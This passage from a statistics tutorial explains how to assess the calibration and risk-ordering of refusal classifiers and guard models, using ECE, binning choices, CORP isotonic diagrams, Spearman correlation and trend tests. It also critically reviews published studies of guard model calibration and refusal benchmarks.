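All five points lie below the diagonal, so the classifier overpredicts refusal across the whole scale. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even in the top bin, where the interval from 0.71 to 0.87 excludes the prediction of 0.9. A single narrow miss would be weaker evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated score has roughly a 23% chance that at least one of five 95% intervals excludes its prediction. The intervals also assume independent prompts, so they are too narrow if many prompts are paraphrases of each other.

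A curve above the diagonal means the score underpredicts refusal. If the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the scores are too extreme, meaning the low ones are too low and the high ones too high. The reverse pattern means the scores are too close to the middle. A flat line at the base rate means the score carries no information about which requests the model will refuse.

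The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n_b prompts in bin b and N in total,

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |mean prediction − observed refusal rate|

In the example, the weighted average gap is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.11. Because every gap has the same sign, this is also the difference between the average prediction (0.32) and the base rate (0.21).

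The weights make ECE depend on the mix of prompts. Here, the lowest bin has half the weight and the smallest gap. If 90% of real requests scored 0.1 and the other scores kept their relative shares, ECE in real traffic would be 0.07, although the points in the diagram would stay where they are. An operator who cares about requests that score above 0.5 learns more from the two gaps in that range than from either average.

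### Choosing the bins

The classifier in the example gives only five values, so each value can have its own bin. Most scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so whoever draws the diagram has to choose the bin edges. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of scores, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of prompts.

The choice between equal-width and equal-count bins matters most when scores bunch together, as refusal scores do in ordinary traffic. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts score below 0.1. With ten equal-width bins, the nine bins above 0.1 hold about 11 prompts each, and a refusal rate based on 11 prompts can easily be off by 15 percentage points. With ten equal-count bins, every rate is based on 100 prompts, but nine of the bins lie below 0.1, where refusals are rare. The diagram then has only one point for the range from 0.1 to 1, where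 the outcome is in doubt.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared the two kinds of bins in simulations. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generated artificial data from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the true error for all three bin-based measures they tried. The result probably carries over to refusal scores, because those bunch near 0 much as the classifiers' confidence scores bunched near 1.

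Equal-count bins are therefore the better default for calculating ECE. For the diagram, it makes sense to split the top bin further, provided the team fixes the edges before looking at the outcomes. Tied scores also need a rule, because in the 1,000-prompt example, five bins of 200 would spread the 500 prompts that score 0.1 across three bins.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

A point can lie on the diagonal even when the predictions in its bin are poorly calibrated. For example, a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 might contain 100 prompts. Fifty of them score 0.45, and the model refuses 30 of those. The other fifty score 0.55, and the model refuses 20. The mean prediction and the refusal rate are both 0.50, so the point lies on the diagonal, but the predictions are 15 percentage points too low for the first fifty prompts and too high by the same amount for the other fifty.

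In this case the refusal rate falls as the score rises, but errors can also cancel when the refusal rate rises with the score. If the model refused 10 of the prompts at 0.45 and 40 of those at 0.55, the gap would again be zero, although the scores in each half would be off by 25 percentage points.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can underestimate the true calibration error but never overestimate it. A bin's gap is the absolute value of the average error inside it, which is never larger than the average absolute error because positive and negative errors can cancel. They also show that for any set of bins there are data on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49.

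That construction is artificial, but they found a milder version in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, a common choice in machine learning, the error appeared to be about 0.02. With finer bins it was at least twice as high, a statistically significant increase. They measured the root mean square gap, but report the same pattern for ECE.

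### Why a perfect score has a positive ECE

Cancellation makes ECE too low, and chance makes it too high. Take a perfectly calibrated score and test it on 200 prompts, spread evenly over ten bins of 20. In a bin with a refusal probability of 0.5, the model should refuse 10 prompts, but it will often refuse 8 or 12 instead, and both results produce a gap of 0.1. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, an excess of refusals in one bin cannot make up for a shortage in another. For a calibrated bin with n prompts and refusal probability p, the average gap is about

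0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 20 prompts per bin, this comes to about 0.09 in the middle of the scale and 0.04 at the ends. Averaging over the ten bins gives a perfectly calibrated score an ECE of about 0.07. Ten times as many prompts would reduce this to about 0.02, while splitting the original prompts into twenty bins would raise it to about 0.10.

Meteorologists studied this bias before it received much attention in machine learning. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard squared-gap estimate of miscalibration is too high in finite samples. In the main machine learning study of the bias, Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence scores had the same distribution as those of a real image classifier. They tested it on 200 cases with 15 equal-width bins and repeated this a million times.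 ECE was systematically large, even though the true calibration error was zero.

The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE overstates the error of well-calibrated scores more than that of poorly calibrated ones. This can lead to wrong decisions. When Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten models, it agreed with their best estimate of the true error for only three models. Their alternative, which adds equal-count bins until the observed rates no longer rise from bin to bin, agreed for seven.

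They also estimated how many cases a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs to detect miscalibration. Detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. These figures are a rough guide because they are for the root mean square gap and one family of simulated curves, but many refusal test sets are small enough that missed calibration errors are a concern.

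Bias in the estimated calibration error can also distort comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows, for squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, that this bias shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. The less accurate of two equally well calibrated models will therefore tend to look worse calibrated. Refusal probabilities have a similar problem because the variance of the refusal outcome, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5. A test set of mostly borderline prompts will produce a higher ECE than one of mostly obvious cases, even if the score is calibrated on both.

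The simplest remedy is to estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated score would have on the same prompts. A simulation keeps the scores fixed, randomly draws a new outcome for each prompt using its predicted probability, and calculates ECE. Over a thousand repetitions for the 1,000-prompt example, ECE averages about 0.02, so chance cannot account for the measured 0.11.

Squared gaps allow a direct correction. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed rate, so one can subtract an estimate of that variance, p(1 − p)/(n − 1). In the top bin of the example, this reduces the squared gap from 0.0100 to 0.0084. Kumar and colleagues took a debiased estimator of this kind from meteorology and proved that the number of samples it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than linearly as for the uncorrected estimator.

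*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. Applied to ordinary ECE, this means using one part to learn whether the predictions in each bin are too high or too low, and the other to measure the gap in that direction. Chance gaps in the second part are as likely to be negative as positive, so they average out. If the direction learned from the first part is wrong for some bin, the estimate will be too low, but this mostly happens where the gap is close to zero, so it has little effect on the estimate.

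None of these corrections removes cancellation, which would remain even with unlimited data. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that earlier theoretical work covered only the bias from finite samples, and analyses that bias together with cancellation. More bins reduce cancellation but make each rate noisier, and Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with sample size. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of prompts and the number and type of bins, and two ECEs are comparable only if these match.

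### Refusal probability and confidence

Many published diagrams for guard models have confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Errors at opposite ends of the refusal-probability scale can cancel in such a diagram, so it can differ completely from a diagram of refusal probability.

Suppose a classifier gives half the prompts a refusal probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and the model refuses 30% of the first half and 90% of the second. In a diagram that plots refusal probability, both points lie 0.1 above the diagonal, and ECE is 0.1. In a diagram that plots confidence, all the prompts sit at 0.8, because a refusal probability of 0.2 means 80% confidence in "answer". The forecast "answer" is right 70% of the time and "refuse" 90% of the time, so accuracy is 80%, which puts the single point on the diagonal and makes ECE zero.

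Using confidence instead of refusal probability merges the two ends of the scale, which can cancel calibration errors but cannot add any. The ECE for confidence is therefore never higher than the ECE for refusal probability, as long as the bins mirror each other around 0.5 and none of them straddles it. A high ECE for confidence means the refusal probabilities are also poorly calibrated, but a low one is only weak evidence that they are well calibrated.

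With only two outcomes, confidence is also never below 0.5. If a study divides the scale from 0 to 1 into 15 equal-width bins, the lowest seven are always empty, and the diagram has at most eight points.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The number of bins can change a diagram as much as the type of bin. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one season of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look very different, and the one with 10 bins has a sharp spike at a forecast of about 0.25, caused by a bin containing few forecasts.

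CORP chooses the bins automatically instead of leaving the choice to the analyst. The name stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and for the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm it uses. CORP assumes that the true refusal rate never falls as the score rises, and uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes.

In a small example, six prompts have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model refuses the second, fifth and sixth. With refusals coded as 1 and answers as 0, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The algorithm starts with each prompt as its own group and merges neighboring groups wherever the refusal rate falls from one to the next. The rate falls from 1 at a score of 0.2 to 0 at 0.4, so these two prompts form a group with a rate of 1/2. The prompt at 0.5 has a lower rate, 0, so it joins the group, and the group's rate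 becomes 1/3. The rates are now 0, 1/3, 1 and 1, which never fall, so the algorithm stops.

The diagram plots these fitted rates against the original scores. The flat stretch at 1/3, from 0.2 to 0.5, is a bin determined by the data. CORP merges nothing where the observed rates already rise. In the 1,000-prompt example they rise from 0.04 to 0.80, so the CORP diagram has the same five points as before, joined by straight lines.

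The CORP curve has the smallest mean squared error on the test data of any non-decreasing curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues also use it to split the Brier score into parts. As the test data grow, the curve converges to the true curve if the true curve never falls. A diagram with a fixed number of bins generally does not converge, because each point remains an average over the same range of the scale. In their simulations, CORP had a smaller error at every sample size than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and than equal-count bins whose number grew with the sample.

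CORP diagrams can have two kinds of uncertainty band. Consistency bands lie around the diagonal and show how far the curve might stray if the score were perfectly calibrated. Computing them involves drawing new outcomes at random with the predicted probabilities, rerunning the algorithm, repeating this many times, and marking the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of the curves at each score. In the example, the band at a score of 0.9 would run from about 0.85 to 0.95, and the observed rate of 0.80 lies outside it.

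Confidence bands surround the fitted curve and show where the true refusal rate might be. The procedure is the same as for consistency bands, except that the new outcomes are drawn from the fitted rates. At a score of 0.9, the 90% confidence band would run from about 0.73 to 0.86. Consistency bands are better for deciding whether a score is miscalibrated, and confidence bands are better for estimating how often the model will refuse at a given score.

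Like the Wilson intervals, both kinds of band assume independent cases, so a team that samples each prompt several times can use each prompt's share of refusals as a single outcome. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) extended CORP from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones, which would include such shares.

The drawback of CORP is that it cannot show a refusal rate that falls as the score rises. In the earlier example, the model refused 30 of the 50 prompts at 0.45 and 20 of the 50 at 0.55. The algorithm merges the two groups and draws a flat line at 0.5. That line is only 0.05 from the diagonal at either score, while the observed rates are 0.15 away. If the reversal is real, CORP makes the score look much better calibrated than it is.

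Dimitriadis and colleagues regard falling rates as artefacts, which they usually are when bins are small. Roelofs and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect rising curves from classifiers trained in the standard way, but they assume that the test data resemble the training data. Refusal classifiers are often applied to new topics or a new version of the chat model, and then a fall in the refusal rate may be real. For example, a classifier might give its highest scores to prompts full of alarming words, even though the updated model has learned to answer those prompts. A long flat stretch in a CORP diagram may hide such a fall, so it is worth plotting the unmerged refusal rates there as well.

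### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues provided the first broad evidence on the calibration of guard models by testing nine of them on twelve public benchmarks. Seven benchmarks label prompts as harmful or not, four label responses the same way, and the last contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Six of the guards can classify prompts, and all nine can classify responses. The study used the benchmark's harm label as the outcome, not a refusal, and calculated ECE by comparing confidence with accuracy in 15 equal-width bins.

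WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%. For responses, the lowest average was 11.4%, for the guard MD-Judge, and the highest was 28.0%. ECE for prompts varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table leaves out the two benchmarks in which every prompt is harmful.

| Guard model | Average ECE, seven prompt benchmarks | Lowest and highest | Average without the two all-harmful benchmarks |
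|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% to 33.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 7.6% to 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 8.2% to 59.4% | 15.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 8.0% to 50.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 12.2% to 34.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% to 68.1% | 19.7% |

Without those two benchmarks, Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest average and most of the differences shrink. A guard that called everything unsafe with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero on an all-harmful benchmark, so a low ECE there is weak evidence of good calibration. Liu and colleagues tried an adjustment that shifts WildGuard strongly towards "unsafe". It reduced WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on these two benchmarks, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set of mostly safe prompts from OpenAI.

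The main finding, that guards tend to be overconfident, applies to six of the nine. According to the appendix, the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge are exceptions. Sampling noise cannot explain errors this large, because most of the benchmarks contain several hundred to a few thousand cases.

The most striking result comes from the jailbreaks. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. Liu and colleagues take the two figures as a sign that a guard can classify well and still report unreliable probabilities, which is fair. It would be natural to conclude that WildGuard was confidently wrong about jailbreaks, but the numbers don't allow that. If T is the number of harmful prompts that the guard flags and E is the number of errors of both kinds, then

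F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

An F1 of 92.8% implies E = 0.155 × T, where T is the number of true positives and E is the number of errors. Since T + E cannot exceed the total number of prompts, at most 13.4% of the classifications were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than this share of wrong answers, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. So more than 21 of the 34.9 points must come from bins in which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied, unless the F1 and ECE were based on different labels.

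Liu and colleagues also split the responses to jailbreaks by the chat model that wrote them. ECE ranged from 3.0% to 49.4% across pairs of guard and chat model, and they concluded that guards are inconsistent from one chat model to another. The extremes are too far apart to be noise, but each of the ten subsets contains only 33 to 69 responses. On 50 responses, a perfectly calibrated guard would show an ECE of about 12% if its confidence were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and about 2.5% if it were always close to 0.95. With subsets this small, a difference between 17% and 23% may well be noise.

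Studies from 2026 again find overconfidence in newer guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in the paper's comparison, has a high ECE and makes many errors with over 90% confidence. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

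## Checking that refusals rise with predicted risk

The classifier in the 1,000-prompt example overpredicts refusal in every bin, but the refusal rate still rises from each bin to the next. The right order is enough for some purposes. For example, reviewers who have time to read 100 prompts and want the ones the model is most likely to refuse can read the 100 with the highest scores, whether the top score is 0.9 or 0.5. Researchers often check the order by sorting requests into bins by predicted risk and looking for a rising refusal rate. This check is easy to pass, because a score that barely separates refusals from answers can produce a rising rate, and a useless score can produce one by chance.

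### Spearman's correlation across bins

Spearman's correlation expresses the agreement between two orders as a number from −1 to 1. To calculate it, rank the bins from 1 to K by score, rank them again by observed refusal rate, and let d be the difference between a bin's two ranks. If no bins tie,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K × (K² − 1))

In the 1,000-prompt example, both rankings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so every d is 0 and the correlation is 1.0. If the model had refused 50 of the prompts scored 0.5 and 30 of those scored 0.7, instead of 30 and 50, the ranks by refusal rate would be 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The sum of d² would be 2, and the correlation would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. AUROC, which compares every refused prompt with every answered one, would fall only from 0.856 to 0.844.

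Tied bins share the average of the ranks they would otherwise take. The formula is then no longer exact, so the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of ranks replaces it. Ties are common at the bottom of the scale, where several bins may contain no refusals.

### What the correlation ignores

Suppose a different classifier sorts the 1,000 prompts into five bins of 200, and the model refuses 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 of them, from the lowest-risk bin to the highest. The refusal rate rises at every step, from 0.200 to 0.220, so the correlation is again 1.0, but AUROC is 0.512, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Moving four of the 210 refusals from the highest bin to the lowest would lower the correlation to −0.6 and AUROC to 0.493.

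The correlation depends only on the order of the rates, so a rise of half a percentage point counts as much as a rise of 30 points. It also gives a bin of 10 prompts the same weight as a bin of 500, and it treats every observed rate as exact. Like AUROC, it does not measure calibration.

The choice of bins can also hide a reversal. In the example with the exchanged counts, merging the bins at 0.5 and 0.7 gives four bins with refusal rates of 0.04, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80. The correlation returns to 1.0, although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

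### Perfect orders by chance

If a score is unrelated to refusals and the bins are of equal size, all orders of the bins' refusal rates are equally likely, ignoring ties. Only one order has refusal rates that rise from each bin to the next-riskier one, so its probability is 1/6 for three bins, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five.

With five bins, four orders differ from the perfect one by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order has a probability of 5/120, or about 4%, of giving a correlation of 0.9 or more. With four bins, only a perfect order is significant at the usual 5% level, and with three bins no order is. With ten bins, a correlation of about 0.56 is enough.

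More bins mean fewer prompts in each, though, so sampling error can put the bins in the wrong order even when the true refusal rates rise with predicted risk. Suppose the team had tested only 100 prompts, with a tenth as many in each bin, and the rates in the 1,000-prompt example were the true rates. The second bin would have 20 prompts with a true refusal rate of 0.15, and the third would have 10 with a rate of 0.30. The two bins would tie or come out in the wrong order about 23% of the time. A correlation below 1.0 on a small test set is therefore poor evidence against a score.

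### Trend tests and isotonic fits

A trend test uses the counts that the rank correlation throws away. The standard one for yes-or-no outcomes in ordered groups takes its name from the statisticians William Cochran and Peter Armitage. Let bin b have score s_b, n_b prompts and x_b refusals, let π be the base rate, and let s̄ be the average score over all prompts. Then

z = sum of s_b × (x_b − n_b × π) / √(π(1 − π) × sum of n_b × (s_b − s̄)²)

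The term x_b − n_b × π is the number of refusals in the bin minus the number expected from the base rate. For the top bin of the 1,000-prompt example, that is 80 − 21 = 59. Weighting these differences by score and adding them up gives 65.8, and dividing by the denominator, 3.54, gives a z of 18.6. If there were no trend, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of samples. For the nearly flat data, with the same five scores, z is 0.55.

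A large z shows that refusals tend to rise with the score, but the rate may still fall between neighbouring bins. With the exchanged counts, z is 17.5 even though the rate drops from 0.50 to 0.30. Comparing the two bins directly is a better test of the drop. The difference of 20 percentage points is 2.9 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the choice of the worst of four neighbouring pairs.

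Isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP diagram, changes nothing in the original example. With the exchanged counts, it merges the two bins that are out of order and gives both a rate of 0.40, which moves 10 of the 210 refusals from one bin to the other. The number of refusals moved describes the reversal more usefully than a correlation of 0.9, because it grows with the size of the drop and the number of prompts.

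An isotonic fit always rises or stays level, so it needs a test of its own. One option is to calculate

sum of n_b × (fitted rate − π)² / (π(1 − π))

and compare the result with what the same calculation gives after shuffling the outcomes at random. The statistic is 357 for the original example. For the nearly flat data it is 0.30, less than the average of about 1.3 that shuffling produces, so there is no sign of a trend.

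| Data | Spearman across bins | AUROC | Trend test, z | Range of isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-prompt example | 1.0 | 0.856 | 18.6 | 0.04 to 0.80 |
| Counts of third and fourth bins exchanged | 0.9 | 0.844 | 17.5 | 0.04 to 0.80 |
| Nearly flat rates | 1.0 | 0.512 | 0.55 | 0.200 to 0.220 |

### Spearman's correlation over individual prompts

Some studies skip the bins and calculate Spearman's correlation between the scores of individual prompts and their outcomes, coded 0 or 1. AUROC and the base rate determine the result.

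Suppose N prompts have N different scores, and rank them from 1 to N. If refused and answered prompts were thoroughly mixed, their average ranks would be equal. If every refused prompt ranked above every answered one, the averages would differ by N/2. In general,

average rank of refused prompts − average rank of answered prompts = N × (AUROC − ½)

The correlation between any quantity and a yes-or-no outcome equals the difference between the two group averages, times √(π(1 − π)), divided by the standard deviation of the quantity. The standard deviation of the ranks 1 to N is very close to N/√12. Putting these together, N cancels:

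Spearman correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3π(1 − π))

The second factor is that the base rate limits how high the correlation can be. At a base rate of 0.21, a score that separates refusals from answers perfectly reaches only about 0.71. The maximum is 0.87 when the model refuses half of the prompts, 0.38 when it refuses 5%, and 0.17 when it refuses 1%. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.69 on a test set with 50% refusals and 0.30 on one with 5%. Someone comparing the two correlations might conclude that the score had failed on the second set, when only the base rate had changed.

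Tied scores raise the correlation somewhat because they reduce the spread of the ranks. For the 1,000-prompt example, the formula gives 0.50, and the exact calculation with ties gives 0.54. The same data have a Spearman correlation of 1.0 across bins and 0.54 across prompts, so if a report gives only "Spearman," readers can't tell which one it is. AUROC is the better choice at prompt level because its maximum does not depend on the base rate.

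### Refusals by moderation score in chat logs

Researchers can use large chat logs to see how refusals rise with risk in real use. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied 15 models in two public collections of conversations, mainly to learn whether users stop writing after a refusal. He also sorted the conversations into ten bins, using a score from OpenAI's moderation service that predicts harm in the user's first message. He set the bin edges using all the models' conversations together, so each bin covers the same range of scores for every model.

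For most of the models with safety training, the refusal rate rose from bin to bin. How far it rose differed enormously. In the top bin, which starts at a score of 0.571, these were some of the rates:

| Model | Refusal rate in the top bin |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 42% |
| Koala 13B | 46% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 69% |
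| Claude Instant 1 | 85% |

Any of these models would have a correlation of 1.0 if its rate rose at every step, even though the rates in the top bin differ almost eightfold. The figures at both ends deserve some caution. Kireyev left Claude Instant 1 out of his main analysis because it had too few refusals in the data. At the other end, a refusal judge's false alarms could make up a noticeable part of an 11% rate, and his two automatic judges disagreed on 11% of the replies they both labelled.

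The ideal policy for a harm score is a step from answering to refusing, so a perfect correlation isn't the right target. A model that answered everything in the lower nine bins and refused everything in the top one would have a correlation of only 0.52, because nine of its ten bins tie at zero. A model whose refusal rate rose gradually from 1% to 10% would get 1.0.

A trend test also assumes that conversations are independent, but logged conversations often are not. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 93% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. People who get a refusal often send the same request again. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, accounting for repeated users increased the standard error of one of Kireyev's main estimates more than sixfold. That estimate measured how users react, but a trend test on the same logs would need the same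 kind of correction, which could easily reduce a z of 6 to 1.

Changes over time can also create a trend. GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of these conversations in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. If users had also sent riskier messages in the later months, refusals would rise with the moderation score even if they did not depend on risk within any month. Repeating the check within each month would rule this out.

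### Three bins for an internal score

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested an internal refusal score on six language models that take video input. The score measures how far a model's hidden state lies along the direction from ordinary replies to refusals. They sorted 1,250 samples for each kind of input into three equal bins by score, then calculated the refusal rate and the share of harmful replies in each bin.

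When the text contained a harmful question, refusals clearly rose from the low bin to the high one and harmful replies became rarer. A single model would put three bins in the right order by chance one time in six, so the evidence comes from the agreement between models. The pattern was much weaker when a harmful video came with a harmless question, and many of the models still refused rarely and gave many harmful replies in the middle and high bins.

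A rank correlation might not reveal this failure, because refusal rates of 5%, 10% and 15% are in perfect order. The bins also make comparison harder. Zhang and colleagues formed them separately for each kind of input, so the "high" bin for harmless questions may cover different scores from the "high" bin for harmful ones. Using the same bin edges throughout would show whether equal scores lead to different refusal rates or whether the harmful videos produce lower scores. If equal scores lead to different refusal rates, the score fails to capture something about the input.

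### Three tiers of biology prompts

Researchers can also order the bins by hand. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did so in *RefusalBench*, a biology benchmark unrelated to the one of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version concerns a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version concerns a protein from an organism or toxin in the most tightly controlled group. They sent each of the 141 prompts five times to each of 19 models.

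| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Spearman across tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.5 |

DeepSeek V3.2 is a real example of the nearly flat case. It refused about four of 705 attempts: none in the benign tier, one in the borderline tier and three in the dual-use tier. The three dual-use refusals could all have come from one prompt. Yet its correlation is the same as that of Grok 4.20, whose refusal rate rises by 79 percentage points.

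GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts less often than benign ones. Weidener and colleagues traced the dip to four kinds of design task and called it inconsistent with a model that responds to risk, but the data don't support such a firm conclusion. Each tier has 235 attempts, and if these were independent, the gap of 6 percentage points would be only 1.3 times its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger because attempts at the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. A second count in the paper gives 59.1% and 50.2%, a gap of 1.9 standard errors, again assuming independence. Because the tasks come in matched versions, the natural test would be to count how many of the 47 tasks had more refusals in the benign version and how many had more in the borderline one.

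The trend over all three tiers is much clearer. With tier scores of 1, 2 and 3, the Cochran–Armitage z for GPT-5.5 is about 6.8 if the attempts are independent and about 3 if the five attempts at a prompt always agree. So GPT-5.5 refuses more as risk rises, with most of the increase between the borderline and dual-use tiers, even though a correlation of 0.5 from three bins makes the relationship look weak.

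Weidener and colleagues also used Spearman's correlation across eight types of task. They ranked the types in advance by how directly a reply could be put to use, and compared this order with how often Anthropic's models refused the benign prompts. They report a correlation of 0.976. With eight items, that value means a single swap of neighbours, but the rates they give contain two reversals. One is a swap of the second and third types, and the other is a complete reversal of the fourth, fifth and sixth:

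| Predicted rank | Task type | Refusal rate, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structure prediction | 10.1% |
| 2 | Bioinformatics scripting | 27.0% |
| 3 | Protocol design | 25.0% |
| 4 | Sequence design | 48.3% |
| 5 | New proteins | 39.2% |
| 6 | Binder design | 33.9% |
| 7 | Enzyme design | 83.6% |
| 8 | Stability optimization | 100.0% |

The sum of d² is 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/504 = 0.88, which is still a strong association for eight items. It depends a good deal on the last row, which covers only three tasks but has the same weight as binder design, which covers nine. Printing the rates beside the coefficient, as this paper does, lets readers check it.

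### The Refusal Index

Spearman's correlation is used differently in work on factual questions, where a model should refuse when it would otherwise answer wrongly. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the Refusal Index as Spearman's correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model refuses and the probability that its answer would be wrong. An index of 1 means that, of any two questions, the model is more likely to refuse the one it is more likely to get wrong.

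Neither probability is visible in a single reply. Pan and colleagues estimate the index by running the test twice. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat only the questions it refused, with instructions that it must answer. Every question then has two labels, which show whether the model refused it and whether the model got it wrong when it did answer. For example, 600 questions might give this table:

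| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in the first pass | 200 | 100 |
| Answered in the first pass | 100 | 200 |

The next step is a Gaussian model. It assumes that each question has two hidden values, a tendency towards refusal and a difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first value exceeds a threshold and answers wrongly when the second exceeds another. The observed refusal and error rates fix the two thresholds. The estimate of ρ is the value that makes the four counts most likely, and a standard formula converts it to Spearman's correlation:

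Refusal Index = 1.91 × arcsin(ρ/2), with the angle in radians

In the example, the model refuses half of the questions and gets half wrong, so both thresholds are zero. A correlation of 0.5 would put exactly a third of the questions in the "refused and wrong" cell, as in the table, and the index is 1.91 × arcsin(0.25) = 0.48. The model keeps 200 of its 300 right answers, whereas it would have kept 150 by refusing at random and all 300 by refusing perfectly.

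Pan and colleagues tested the index on 16 models and five data sets. One data set was SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. Another drew its questions from Wikipedia, and the other three gave the model misleading, contradictory or insufficient text. They also used four system prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. A good measure of whether a model refuses the right questions shouldn't change much when the model only becomes more cautious.

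For five models on SimpleQA, the index varied less across the four prompts than the alternatives did. Its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for the F-score that SimpleQA uses and 39% for the refusal rate. The index was less steady for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. The paper also reports an average change of +0.07, relative to the mean, between the least and most cautious prompts, but rises and falls partly cancel in this average. The average absolute change is 0.18.

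Rankings of models by the index were less stable. Pan and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings in eight test settings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for the F-score. They argue that the F-score's agreement comes mostly from differences in accuracy and refusal rate. After they removed the effects of both, the index had the highest agreement, at 0.49 against 0.39 for the F-score. But when they removed only the effect of refusal rate, the index had lower agreement than the F-score, at 0.35 against 0.48. The index seems to measure something separate from accuracy, but a ranking based on it may well change with the data set.

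The Gaussian model is harder to test than the paper suggests. Pan and colleagues compared it with three other ways of linking the hidden values and found that it fitted best on average. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, which any model with a sufficiently flexible parameter can match exactly. Differences in fit are therefore weak evidence about the true shape of the relationship. Better evidence is that the index stays steady across the four prompts, because each prompt sets a different refusal threshold.

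Randomness in the replies is a more serious difficulty. The method treats a refusal as a sign that the refusal probability has passed a threshold, but a model with a refusal probability of 0.6 will answer 40% of the time. If a model's refusal probability equals its error probability on every question, its index is 1 by definition. Suppose these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and refusals and errors are independent random draws. A third of the questions will then be "refused and wrong", since the average of p² is 1/3. The expected table is the one above, and the estimate is 0.48. An estimate well below 1 can therefore result from random replies as well as from poor judgment about which questions to refuse.

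Repeated sampling avoids this problem but takes much more compute. Pan and colleagues sampled each SimpleQA question 100 times, used the share of non-refusals as a score for predicting whether the answer would be right, and calculated that score's AUROC for each model. Across models, the correlation between this AUROC and the index was 0.85. This supports using the index to compare models with less compute, but not treating its value as the true rank correlation.

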